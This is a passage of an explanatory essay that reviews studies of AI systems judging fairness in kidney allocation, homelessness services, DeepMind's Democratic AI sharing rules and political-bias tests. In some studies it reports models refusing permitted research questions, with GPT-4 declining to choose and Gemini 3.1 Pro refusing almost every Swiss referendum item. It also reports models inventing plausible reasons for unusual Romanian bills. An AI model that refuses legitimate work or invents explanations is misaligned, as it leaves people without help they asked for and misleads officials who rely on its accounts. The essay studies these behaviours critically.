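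The main comparison includes no version of Claude and no model newer than GPT-5.6-Terra. Its Gemini models are from the 2.5 generation, although Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Most of the people came from the United States and Canada, and the questions leave out need and merit, which are much of what a housing office has to consider.

### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Need and merit are central to the cases, which earlier researchers had put to members of the public.

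In the first fourteen cases, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, or how many family members depended on them. The models mostly agreed with the human majority that a younger patient or a lighter drinker should come first. But when the patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more, as most people did, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

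Larger differences appeared when considerations conflicted. In a second experiment, the patients varied in age, drinking and general health, and the researchers compared the models with 289 people. People usually gave age more weight than drinking, but they made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of other factors. Some philosophers criticise rules of this kind because they let one consideration override any amount of another.

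A third set of cases separated easy choices from contested ones. When one patient had the stronger claim on every count, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In several of the contested cases, most models chose the patient whom most people rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more to time spent waiting. A high overall rate of agreement could therefore come mainly from the easy cases, where people don't need advice.

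### Why a model that always answers can hide a tie

The same models rarely changed their answers when a case was repeated. Across the fourteen cases, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. Each model answered every case 60 times, and between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of its answers differed from its usual answer, depending on the model. Dickerson and colleagues then added a third option, to flip a coin. People used it in most of the cases. Models hardly used it, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still used it much less than people did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but models still rarely chose it.

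Indecision can be informative. A person may hesitate because two patients' claims seem equally strong, because an important fact is missing, or because she doesn't want to be the one who decides. A hospital committee would respond differently to each reason, perhaps by holding a lottery, ordering another test or asking someone else. If the model only names a patient, the committee has no reason to do any of these.

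Suppose 52 per cent of people would give a donated kidney to a 40-year-old patient, and 48 per cent would give it to a 50-year-old with two children. A model that slightly favours younger patients might choose the younger one in all of the next 100 such cases. The older patients would get no kidneys, though nearly half the public would have chosen them. The model's recommendations would also look the same as if everyone had agreed.

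Training on human decisions helped only partly. The researchers had 132 people each judge 40 pairs of patients, then trained four smaller models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. When the best model had to pick a patient, its accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent, which is about as accurate as a simple decision tree. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had been undecided.

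### When the only difference is blame

In another kind of kidney case, newer models choose to let chance decide most of the time. The two patients are identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. That patient has stopped, and the doctor expects both to recover equally well and live equally long. The model can give the kidney to either patient or have the recipient picked at random. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, and ran seven of them both with and without time to reason.

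In an earlier survey, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient who never had the habit. The models chose at random in 82.6 per cent of trials. Models and people gave almost the same ratings for responsibility for the habit, 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But models agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit, rating that statement 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

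Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasoning that five of the models wrote out. In 279 answers, a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97 per cent of these, the model acknowledged the responsibility and then gave fairness as its reason for setting it aside. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a keyword program sorted the answers and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

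Taken at face value, these random choices express a judgement that both patients deserve the same chance. If past conduct shouldn't count, the patients have equal claims, and a lottery respects that equality. A coin toss can also reflect indecision, but the effect of rewording the third option fits the equal-claims explanation. Five of the models chose it 79.3 per cent of the time when it was "decide randomly", 73.5 per cent when it was "flip a coin", and 59.1 per cent when it was "decline to choose".

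Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to the patient without the habit almost every time, but GPT-5.4-mini gave it to the patient with the habit in about a fifth of trials. Only 3.2 per cent of people chose the patient with the habit.

These results seem to contradict the earlier study, in which models hardly ever flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues explain that patients in the earlier cases differed in ways many people accept as relevant, such as age and health. This doesn't fully explain why the models favoured the lighter drinker when patients differed only in drinking. But those cases didn't rule out a medical difference, so the models may have taken heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. The two studies also share only one model, Llama 3.3, so changes in training could account for some of the difference.

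The preference for chance also depended on the format of the questions, which had nothing to do with the patients. In the main experiment, each model answered a long series of related questions in one session. When the researchers asked each question separately, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent, though random choice was still the most common answer.

### Real waiting lists

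Two studies used real records, which are messier than any of these cases. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used data from the United States transplant network. They first asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro whether particular kidneys suited particular candidates. A kidney was suitable if the candidate had a compatible blood type, a height within 12.5 centimetres of the donor's and a weight within 15 kilograms. Even with these rules in the prompt, GPT-4o was right 88 per cent of the time, Gemini 84 and Claude 80, and Claude missed half of the suitable pairs. A few lines of ordinary code would get every pair right.

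The researchers then had each model rank fifteen suitable candidates for each of 20 kidneys. They shuffled the list three times and repeated each order five times. GPT-4o was the least consistent. One candidate's rank had a standard deviation of 4.3 places with GPT-4o, 2.4 with Claude and less than one with Gemini. But for the one kidney that the researchers examined closely, the models put the same two people at the top and the same two at the bottom.

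Murray and colleagues conclude that all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the prompt left out blood type, height and weight. Their table supports this for Claude and GPT-4o but shows Gemini ranking both groups lower. The study has no human or official ranking for comparison, so it can't show whether the candidates who moved up had stronger claims.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) did have an official ranking. They used 1,584 assessments of households that sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The city's policy is to put the most vulnerable first, and its main scoring tool adds up points for answers about health, housing history and similar matters. To keep the records confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers, which limited them to small versions of Llama and DeepSeek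 with 8 and 7 billion parameters. Each model compared about 40 per cent of all possible pairs of households, and the researchers turned the results into a full ranking. They then repeated the whole process.

A correlation of 1 means two rankings are in identical order, and 0 means they have no relationship. Llama's two rankings of the same households had correlations between 0.13 and 0.25, depending on whether the households were single adults, families or young people. DeepSeek's ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A household near the top of the list in one run could easily be in the middle in the next. Correlations between the models' rankings and the city's main score ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. The prompt mentioned household need but didn't give the city's scoring rules, which may explain some of the disagreement with the official tool but can't explain why each model's rankings changed between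 runs.

The official score is a doubtful standard. Critics say it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. It also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly. Among single adults, someone who received intensive housing help had a higher official score than someone who didn't about 69 per cent of the time, while Llama ranked the recipient higher about 62 per cent of the time. For families and young people, neither the official score nor the models did much better than chance. Caseworkers' decisions are hard to predict partly because they also depend on which homes are free at the time.

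Larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were tested on only ten pairs of household profiles, which had been published in an earlier study. They usually gave the same answer when given the same pair again. Like the members of the public in the earlier study, they were inconsistent across pairs, sometimes favouring the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again and sometimes the one at lower risk. When the prompt contained only predictions of that risk, every model except GPT-3.5 mostly gave the scarcer, longer-term housing to the household at lower risk, which is the reverse of the city's policy.

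GPT-4 at first declined to choose, on the ground that it wasn't qualified. Pokharel and colleagues repeated the prompt until it gave an answer they could classify. This made the experiment possible, but an official could do the same and end up with a recommendation that doesn't mention the refusal. The ranking results may not hold for leading models, which are far larger than the two that ranked the full lists, but they do show what an office might get if it installed a small model to protect its clients' privacy.

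### When is a different answer a wrong one?

A model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily mistaken, although researchers often call such a gap misalignment. People were divided in the kidney surveys, and a majority can be wrong. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether the patient could have known that the habit was dangerous. When the patient neither knew nor had easy access to the information, the models' average rating of responsibility for the habit fell from 6.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while people's average ratings stayed within 0.03 of a point. Most accounts of responsibility make some allowance for unavoidable ignorance, so the models' answer seems easier to defend here.

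Survey answers may also be first reactions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Four of them changed their opinions during the conversation, so a model that matched everyone's first answers would have been wrong about some of their final ones. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

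A model's answers do need to match people's when its job is to represent them. Someone who sends a software agent to negotiate over an inheritance wants it to accept what she would accept. A council that uses a model to estimate what residents think is fair needs to know how their opinions vary, including how many are undecided. In both cases, even a well-reasoned answer fails if the people represented don't share it.

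Inconsistency is easier to judge. If shuffling the list changes who gets the kidney, at least one of the rankings depends on something other than the patients. That is a fault whether the hospital wants to save the most years of life, help the worst off or reward those who looked after their health. A real tie is a partial exception, since either patient would be an acceptable choice. But the system should report a tie, so that the hospital can hold an open lottery instead of leaving the outcome to the order of a spreadsheet.

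People who answer "Is your share acceptable?" and "Would you swap it?" differently aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because the two questions call for different decisions. That doesn't explain GPT-4o's reversal on equal divisions, since the people, the goods and the request for the fairest division stayed the same and only the menu of options was new.

People are inconsistent too, and neither of the waiting-list studies gave human caseworkers the same files twice, so caseworkers might do no better than the models. Still, changing a decision after thinking about a patient's situation is different from changing it because her name has moved down the page. A housing office can test for this effect of order without first agreeing on a theory of fairness, by running the same files through the system twice in different orders and counting how many households gain or lose a home.

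## Can a machine design a sharing rule that people prefer to human ones?

A council that doesn't trust a model's opinion about particular households could instead have a machine write the sharing rule, let people live under it for a while, and then ask whether they want to keep it. Researchers at DeepMind tried this with a small investment game, and the machine's rule won more votes than the human rules it competed with. The machine learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that raise its score. It wasn't a language model and gave no arguments about fairness.

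### Taxes for simulated workers

An earlier project used the same kind of training without any people. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, simulated an economy of four or ten workers who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A simulated government set tax rates for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally. The workers learned to earn more for less labour, while the government learned to raise a score the researchers had chosen, such as income equality multiplied by total output. With four workers, the learned taxes scored 12 per cent higher on this measure than taxes from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and 8.6 per cent higher with ten.

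Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the top earner made that worker buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and cut the incomes of the poorest workers. High earners also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

Real workers might respond differently. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that the original system set tax rates above 50 per cent at every income and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions aren't meant for the real world.

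### Four players and a shared fund

DeepMind's Democratic AI project took both the behaviour and the goal from people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an online game for money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divided it among the four.

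The researchers started with three human-made rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, on the idea that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for the advantages they started with. Under this rule, giving 2 coins out of 2 earns twice as much as giving 5 out of 10.

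Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The rich player gives 5 and the others give everything. Contributions come to 11 coins, and the fund grows to 17.6. In the table, *C* is the total contributed, *c* is a player's own contribution, *f* is the fraction of their coins they gave, and *F* is the sum of the four fractions, here 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5.

| Rule | Payout | Rich player's payout | Each poor player's payout | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
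|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6*C* ÷ 4 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 9.40 | 4.40 |
| Libertarian | 1.6*c* | 8.00 | 3.20 | 13.00 | 3.20 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6*C* × *f* ÷ *F* | 2.51 | 5.03 | 7.51 | 5.03 |

The poor players do best under the liberal egalitarian rule, but it gives the rich player a reason to stop contributing. By giving nothing, that player would finish with 10 coins instead of 7.51, and each poor player's payout would drop to 3.20. Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone has a reason to keep their coins, because each coin given returns only 0.4 to the giver. A poor player who kept both coins would finish with 5.60 instead of 4.40. Under the libertarian rule, everyone gains by giving everything, but the rich player would then have 16 coins and the others 3.20 each.

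Real players' behavior largely matched this arithmetic. Contributions declined under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players quickly learned to contribute, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. A popular rule therefore has to satisfy three poor voters without discouraging contributions from the player who has the most to invest.

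### Training a rule to win votes

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues first built virtual players. They trained neural networks on games from about 4,000 participants to predict how much each player would contribute next. The virtual players also voted. In the pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to the coins they started with, so the researchers made each virtual player more likely to vote for the rule that paid it better on that measure.

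To find a strong opponent for the machine, they mixed the three human rules in many ways and held a tournament with the virtual players, which the liberal egalitarian rule won. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports no voting cycles, unlike in the vote over Ruth and Omar's laptop. In training, the machine used what each player had received and given in the current round to divide the fund, and it adjusted its rule to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian one. It had no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the rule simple enough to describe.

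Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the machine's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. They then voted for the rule they wanted to use in the last four rounds, which were also paid. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

The machine's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. The narrowest win depended on how unequal the players' endowments were. In the two most unequal settings combined, the machine's rule got 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, and the preprint gives 43.5 per cent for endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2. That loss may not be reliable, because the researchers tested only whether the machine had a reliable lead,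 and players in the same group tend to vote alike.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the winning rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they gave, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It thus combined help for those who started with less, which is usually associated with the political left, with a harsh penalty for free riders, rich or poor.

### Rational players and human referees

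Koster and colleagues also trained a second machine on simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings. People preferred the original machine's rule by 57.2 per cent to 42.8. When players started with unequal amounts, the second rule paid mostly the poor players and gave the rich one little. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left the poor players worse off as well. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular. The data on human behaviour therefore seem to have mattered most when players started with unequal amounts.

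In the last test, the machine's rule competed against 61 former players whom the researchers had trained as referees. The referees divided the fund by hand each round and earned £2 for every vote they won. Players started with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, which were among the hardest for the machine, but its rule still won 62.4 per cent of the votes. The referees responded less than the machine did to what players gave. In particular, they paid poor players too little for contributing generously from the little they had.

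The machine beat human referees who had the same goal and a financial incentive to pursue it, but the referees had far less practice. They trained for about an hour, mostly on three ten-round games, while the machine's training included roughly five million simulated games under its own rule. The referees were also ordinary participants recruited online. An economist with a month to study the game might have found a better rule, especially since the liberal egalitarian formula, which people invented long before, did so well.

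### A rule that people could read

DeepMind's next experiment suggests that people can also improve on what a machine discovers. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a pool that could run out, as a fishery can. The pool started at its limit of 200 units. In each round, a manager divided units among four players, who chose how much to return and kept the rest as earnings. Whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent and went back into the pool, up to its limit. This time the researchers trained the machine to maximise the players' total earnings over the game rather than their votes.

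Equal division usually emptied the pool, because players could take their share and return nothing. Division in proportion to each player's last return kept more games going. But anyone who returned nothing got no units in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were shut out for good. Under this rule, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of those ended with all four players still receiving units.

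Players under the machine's rule earned about 150 per cent more than those under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. The machine divided units more equally when the pool was full and was stricter when it was low. It also shut out players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It made a smaller gain in keeping everyone involved, with all four players still active at the end of about 36 per cent of its games, compared with 30 per cent under a fixed half-and-half mixture of equal and proportional division.

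The machine's policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule that imitated its main feature. The rule mixes equal and proportional division, giving equal division a weight of (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup>, where *R* is the number of units in the pool. When the pool is full, the weight is 1 and each player gets 50 units. At 180 units, the weight is about 0.1, so a player who returned nothing last time gets only about 4 units. Most of the pool is therefore divided proportionally until it is almost full.

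In a test with new players, the simple rule produced about the same total earnings as the machine and shared them more equally. After the researchers retrained the machine on the new data, it produced higher earnings than the simple rule but also more inequality, and players still preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

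Part of this preference may have come from the instructions. Players under the simple rule read how it worked, whereas players under the machine read only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the manager it had played with, so no player compared the two directly. Still, the more profitable rule was less popular, so a government that trains a machine to maximise income shouldn't assume that people will like the result.

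Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) later used the same approach of learning a rule and then simplifying it. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, they simulated many overlapping pools, with some players connected to far more pools than others. Equal division drove cooperation close to zero, and proportional division kept it at about half. A learned rule raised it to nearly 100 per cent, with much less inequality than proportional division. The simplified version protects the least connected players from running out, rewards contributions from those in the middle, and stops the best connected from accumulating too much. No people took part, so nobody knows whether people would cooperate as much or like the rule.

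### What the votes measured

Philosophers disagree about how much popular opinion can reveal about justice. David Miller gives it a central role in constructing principles of justice. In a published exchange with him, Baderin, Busen and colleagues criticise several parts of this method. Alice Baderin, for example, doubts Miller's assumption that people's general principles can serve as a check on their particular political judgements.

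Even someone who agrees with Miller would need evidence about what people believe is just, but the players in Democratic AI voted on which rule they wanted to play under. After voting, they were asked, among other questions, which of the two referees was fairer and which would leave them better off. Their answers about fairness helped predict their votes, but their answers about personal gain predicted them far better. The preprint describes the voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". The virtual voters used to train the machine voted only according to their own payouts. The human players also knew whether they were rich or poor when they voted, unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, who choose principles without knowing their own position.

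An old objection to utilitarianism also applies to a machine that maximises votes. If most people want a racial minority to have less, a utilitarian who counts every preference must count that one too. Critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that we don't need to count the racists to know that a racist policy is wrong. Utilitarians often answer that such policies rarely produce the most welfare in the long run, partly because people can unlearn their prejudices. That defence doesn't work for the machine, because its score depends on what voters want when they vote.

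In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh argue that AI researchers use the word "democratic" too loosely, and give the DeepMind project as one of three examples. In their view, democracy involves not only majority voting but also leaders who make strategic decisions, organisations that speak for different groups, and public debate in which people may change their minds. A system that adds up existing preferences leaves these out. The experiment had one advantage over most elections, because every voter had lived under both options. But players could change their minds only by seeing what happened to their coins, and nobody had to justify a choice to the person who would lose from it.

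DeepMind also built the "Habermas Machine" to help people deliberate. It writes statements meant to express a group's shared view, and more than 5,700 people tested it on subjects such as Brexit and immigration. They preferred its statements to human-written ones, and their opinions moved closer together. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence of success. Democratic AI is open to a similar objection, because its researchers both trained and judged the rule by votes. New players' preference for the rule shows that the training worked, but it can't show that votes were the right thing to train for.

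### Minorities with nothing to withhold

Three poor players can always outvote one rich player, but the winning rule gave the rich player a reason to contribute. This was necessary because the rich player had the most to invest, and everyone lost out when that player stopped contributing under the rule trained on rational players. In this game, the rich player's ability to stop contributing protected the minority.

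Many minorities have no such power. Suppose a hundred residents share a fund, and five need expensive care at home. Ending the care would raise the payout to the other 95 without reducing what anyone contributes. If residents voted as the virtual players did, a machine trained to maximise votes would learn to end the care.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but argue that it is less serious in their game because, as with real incomes, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. Their numbers help the poor as a group, but not a small group within them, such as the five residents who need care. The researchers suggest building protections for minorities into the machine's goal, much as laws limit what majorities can do. This could work, but someone would have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, and a majority vote is a poor way to decide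 that.

Simulated voters have produced this kind of exploitation. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models played workers who elected someone to set their taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. The models were small and no people took part, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often real voters would behave this way.

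### From a game to an economy

The machine's rule depends on the fraction of their coins each player gave, which is easy to calculate in the game because the computer hands out the coins. A tax office can see what people earn but not what they could have earned, so it can't easily tell a talented person who works little from a less talented one who works hard. The AI Economist's simulated government also could observe trades but not skill. A real government using the DeepMind rule would have to estimate how much each person could earn, and people would have a reason to hide it.

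Tacchetti and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee these learned rules will withstand people who try to exploit them. People who know their choices will train the next version may also change how they play to influence it. Players in the DeepMind game had no such opportunity. They were strangers from Britain and the United States who played for about half an hour and could earn at most £8. Chance decided who was rich, so the question of who deserves what, which divides real taxpayers, hardly arose.

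The players also didn't know that a machine had designed one of the rules, because the screen called the referees only "A" and "B". This made the comparison fairer, but the votes don't show whether people would accept rules they knew came from a machine. Koster and colleagues point out that players might have preferred a human referee simply for being human. Players also received no explanation of the rules before voting, though citizens would expect one before a change in the tax system.

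Koster and colleagues state that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'". They present Democratic AI as a way to discover rules, with elected representatives deciding whether to adopt them. Once adopted, the machine's rule would determine what each person received, so representatives would need to understand it before they voted.

The simple pool rule from 2025 comes closest to meeting that need, because its generosity depends mainly on one number, an exponent. Lowering the exponent from 22 to 5 would give a player who had returned nothing about 27 units from a pool of 180, instead of 4. A representative who found the original rule too harsh could propose that change, and researchers could use the virtual players to estimate how much sooner the pool would run out.

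## Whose values would the machine's advice carry?

A language model's advice depends on the same kind of judgement as the pool rule but, unlike the rule, has no exponent that a representative could adjust. A slight difference in that judgement can change which policy the model recommends.

### One number, two policies

Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. Under policy A, people in the poorer group have an income of 20 and people in the richer group have 100. Under policy B, the incomes are 30 and 70. Total income is higher under policy A, but the poorer group is better off under policy B.

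Economists often compare such outcomes using a formula with one number for aversion to inequality, usually written *ε*. For two incomes, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, the formula is

*W* = [(*y*<sub>1</sub><sup>1−*ε*</sup> + *y*<sub>2</sub><sup>1−*ε*</sup>) ÷ 2]<sup>1/(1−*ε*)</sup>

*W* is the income that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the unequal incomes. When *ε* is 0, *W* is the ordinary average and inequality doesn't matter. When *ε* is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the square root of *y*<sub>1</sub> × *y*<sub>2</sub> instead. As *ε* becomes very large, *W* approaches the lower income, and the formula turns into maximin.

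| *ε* | *W* under policy A | *W* under policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | A |
| 0.8 | 47.7 | 46.7 | A |
| 1 | 44.7 | 45.8 | B |
| 1.3 | 40.6 | 44.6 | B |

The ranking reverses just below 0.9. Under policy A, an adviser who uses 0.8 gives an extra pound for a poorer person 3.6 times as much weight as a pound for a richer one, and an adviser who uses 1 gives it five times as much. Both care a good deal about poverty and would agree about many policies, but they disagree about this one.

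The UK Treasury publishes its formula for giving more weight to benefits for poorer households in *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending proposals. Analysts divide the national median income by the median income of the group that benefits, then raise the result to the power of 1.3. A pound for a group on half the national median therefore counts about two and a half times as much as a pound for a group on the median. Analysts must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones, so a minister can see what difference the weights make.

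The government isn't entirely consistent. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) uses 1.0 for a closely related number, and cites earlier values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. Policy B comes out ahead with all three values, but the result of a closer choice could depend on which one is used. Because the numbers are published, critics can point out the mismatch and argue for a change. The *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* has a section on how to choose the value.

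The Treasury presents 1.3 as an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer, which is partly a factual question. Someone who also thinks the worse off deserve priority, beyond the greater benefit they get from each pound, would want a higher number.

A language model has no published *ε*. It will supply a number if asked, but its advice about a housing budget may not follow that number. A tester could instead infer one by offering the model many pairs of policies and seeing where its choice switches from one policy to the other. But the models that divided goods and judged shares often changed their answers when researchers changed the question, so the result might not apply to differently worded requests. Most researchers have measured broader political leanings instead.

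### Motions in three parliaments

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the introductory arguments from each motion, leaving only the proposal, and compared the models' votes with those of the parties.

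In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones, especially the far right. The Dutch results were more mixed. When the researchers placed models and parties on two scales based on expert ratings, the models were centre-left on economics but near the middle on social questions, well away from the most progressive parties.

The researchers also changed which party was said to have proposed a motion. Models were often less likely to support the same text when it was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini showed this effect strongly in all three countries. A politician may have good reason to care who proposed a motion, but an office that asks for advice on a proposal's merits would not want the party's name to change the answer.

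These models are well behind current ones. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rewording the instructions changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern.

### Which way will the policy work?

A political leaning can also affect forecasts, which look more neutral than votes. Someone who favours free markets might expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while someone who favours government intervention might expect employment to hold up. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals and identified 1,056 on which the two outlooks would predict different results. Four AI models classified the findings, and two economics professors who checked a sample accepted at least 93 per cent of the labels.

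In 878 of these cases, the published finding matched one of the two predictions. Lee and colleagues asked 20 models to predict the direction of each effect. Closed models, such as GPT and Claude, were on average 8.5 percentage points more accurate when the intervention-oriented prediction was right than when the market-oriented one was. For open models, which anyone can download, the gap was 14.2 points. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the intervention-oriented prediction was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the exceptions and did slightly better when the market-oriented prediction was right.

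Much of this gap may not be ideological. The published finding favoured the intervention side in 507 cases and the market side in 371. Average accuracy was 70.3 per cent in the first group and 59.8 per cent in the second. That is about 150 mistakes in each, which makes a higher error rate in the smaller group. An unsure forecaster who guesses the more common answer will produce this pattern without any political motive.

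A second measure, based on the direction of the mistakes, shows a smaller lean. Among closed models, mistakes favouring intervention outnumbered those favouring markets by an average of 2.3 per cent of all mistakes. The figure for open models was 7.3 per cent.

The accuracy gap matters to a government whatever its cause, because it was large on subjects where governments spend heavily. It was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1 point in trade. An overoptimistic forecast can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees about the values. Suppose a council has settled on an *ε* of 1.3 and a model forecasts that policy B will raise the poorer group's income to 30. On that forecast the council should choose B, but if the true figure is 25 and the other incomes are unchanged, policy A is better.

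### Progressive answers and cautious votes

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals several times a year, with an official booklet that explains each one. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) used this system to compare two ways of measuring the same models' politics.

The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models all fell in a narrow region on the centre-left. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

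The second was a set of 48 proposals that the country had voted on between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries and asked for a yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time in the main test. The other eight agreed most with parties in the centre and centre-right. They agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it would take in the votes.

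Grok 4.20 supported only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large only eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias against change rather than a bias towards the right. Some models' answers also varied with the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half.

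Barmettler thinks models may endorse progressive principles but back away when a specific bill brings costs. That may be part of the explanation, but the two tests also differ in their answer options, since Smartvote allows "rather yes" and "rather no". Smartvote also asks about specific measures, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The parliamentary motions were specific too, yet the models in that study still sided with the left.

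A model's general tendency to say yes or no could explain some of the conflict. Left-wing parties in Switzerland tend to recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing there, regardless of why it rejects them. A model that readily accepts requests for government action could look left-wing in a parliament where the left supports many such motions. The studies also used different models, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

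An office that wants to know a model's leanings should test it on the kind of decision the model will advise on, in the language the office's staff use. It should also ask about each policy and its opposite. If a model opposes both "end payments to households near the limit" and "keep payments to households near the limit", its answers show a habit of refusing rather than a view on rent support.

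In some offices, a larger problem may be that the model lacks knowledge of the local background. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models to explain the reasons for 15 Romanian bills. The models did well on routine bills, such as those putting European Union directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for bills with unusual political origins. Lucau and Voicu argue that this lack of knowledge is a greater danger to legislators than a stable ideological lean. Their study can't settle that comparison, because they measured how closely the models' explanations resembled the official ones and didn't measure ideology.

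### Where a model gets its values

Political slants in a language model's initial training text can carry over into later tasks, according to research that Lee and colleagues review. Developers then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Barmettler cites evidence that this second stage moves models from near the political centre to the left, towards the opinions of liberals with higher incomes. The raters and their instructions may therefore influence the advice a council gets from the model, without anyone on the council knowing who the raters were.

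Another study in Lee and colleagues' review found that training for truthfulness strengthened left-leaning answers in larger models. The examples of true statements may have had a political slant, or some questions on political tests may have factual answers that favour one side. In the second case, a developer who forced the model back to the centre would make it less accurate.

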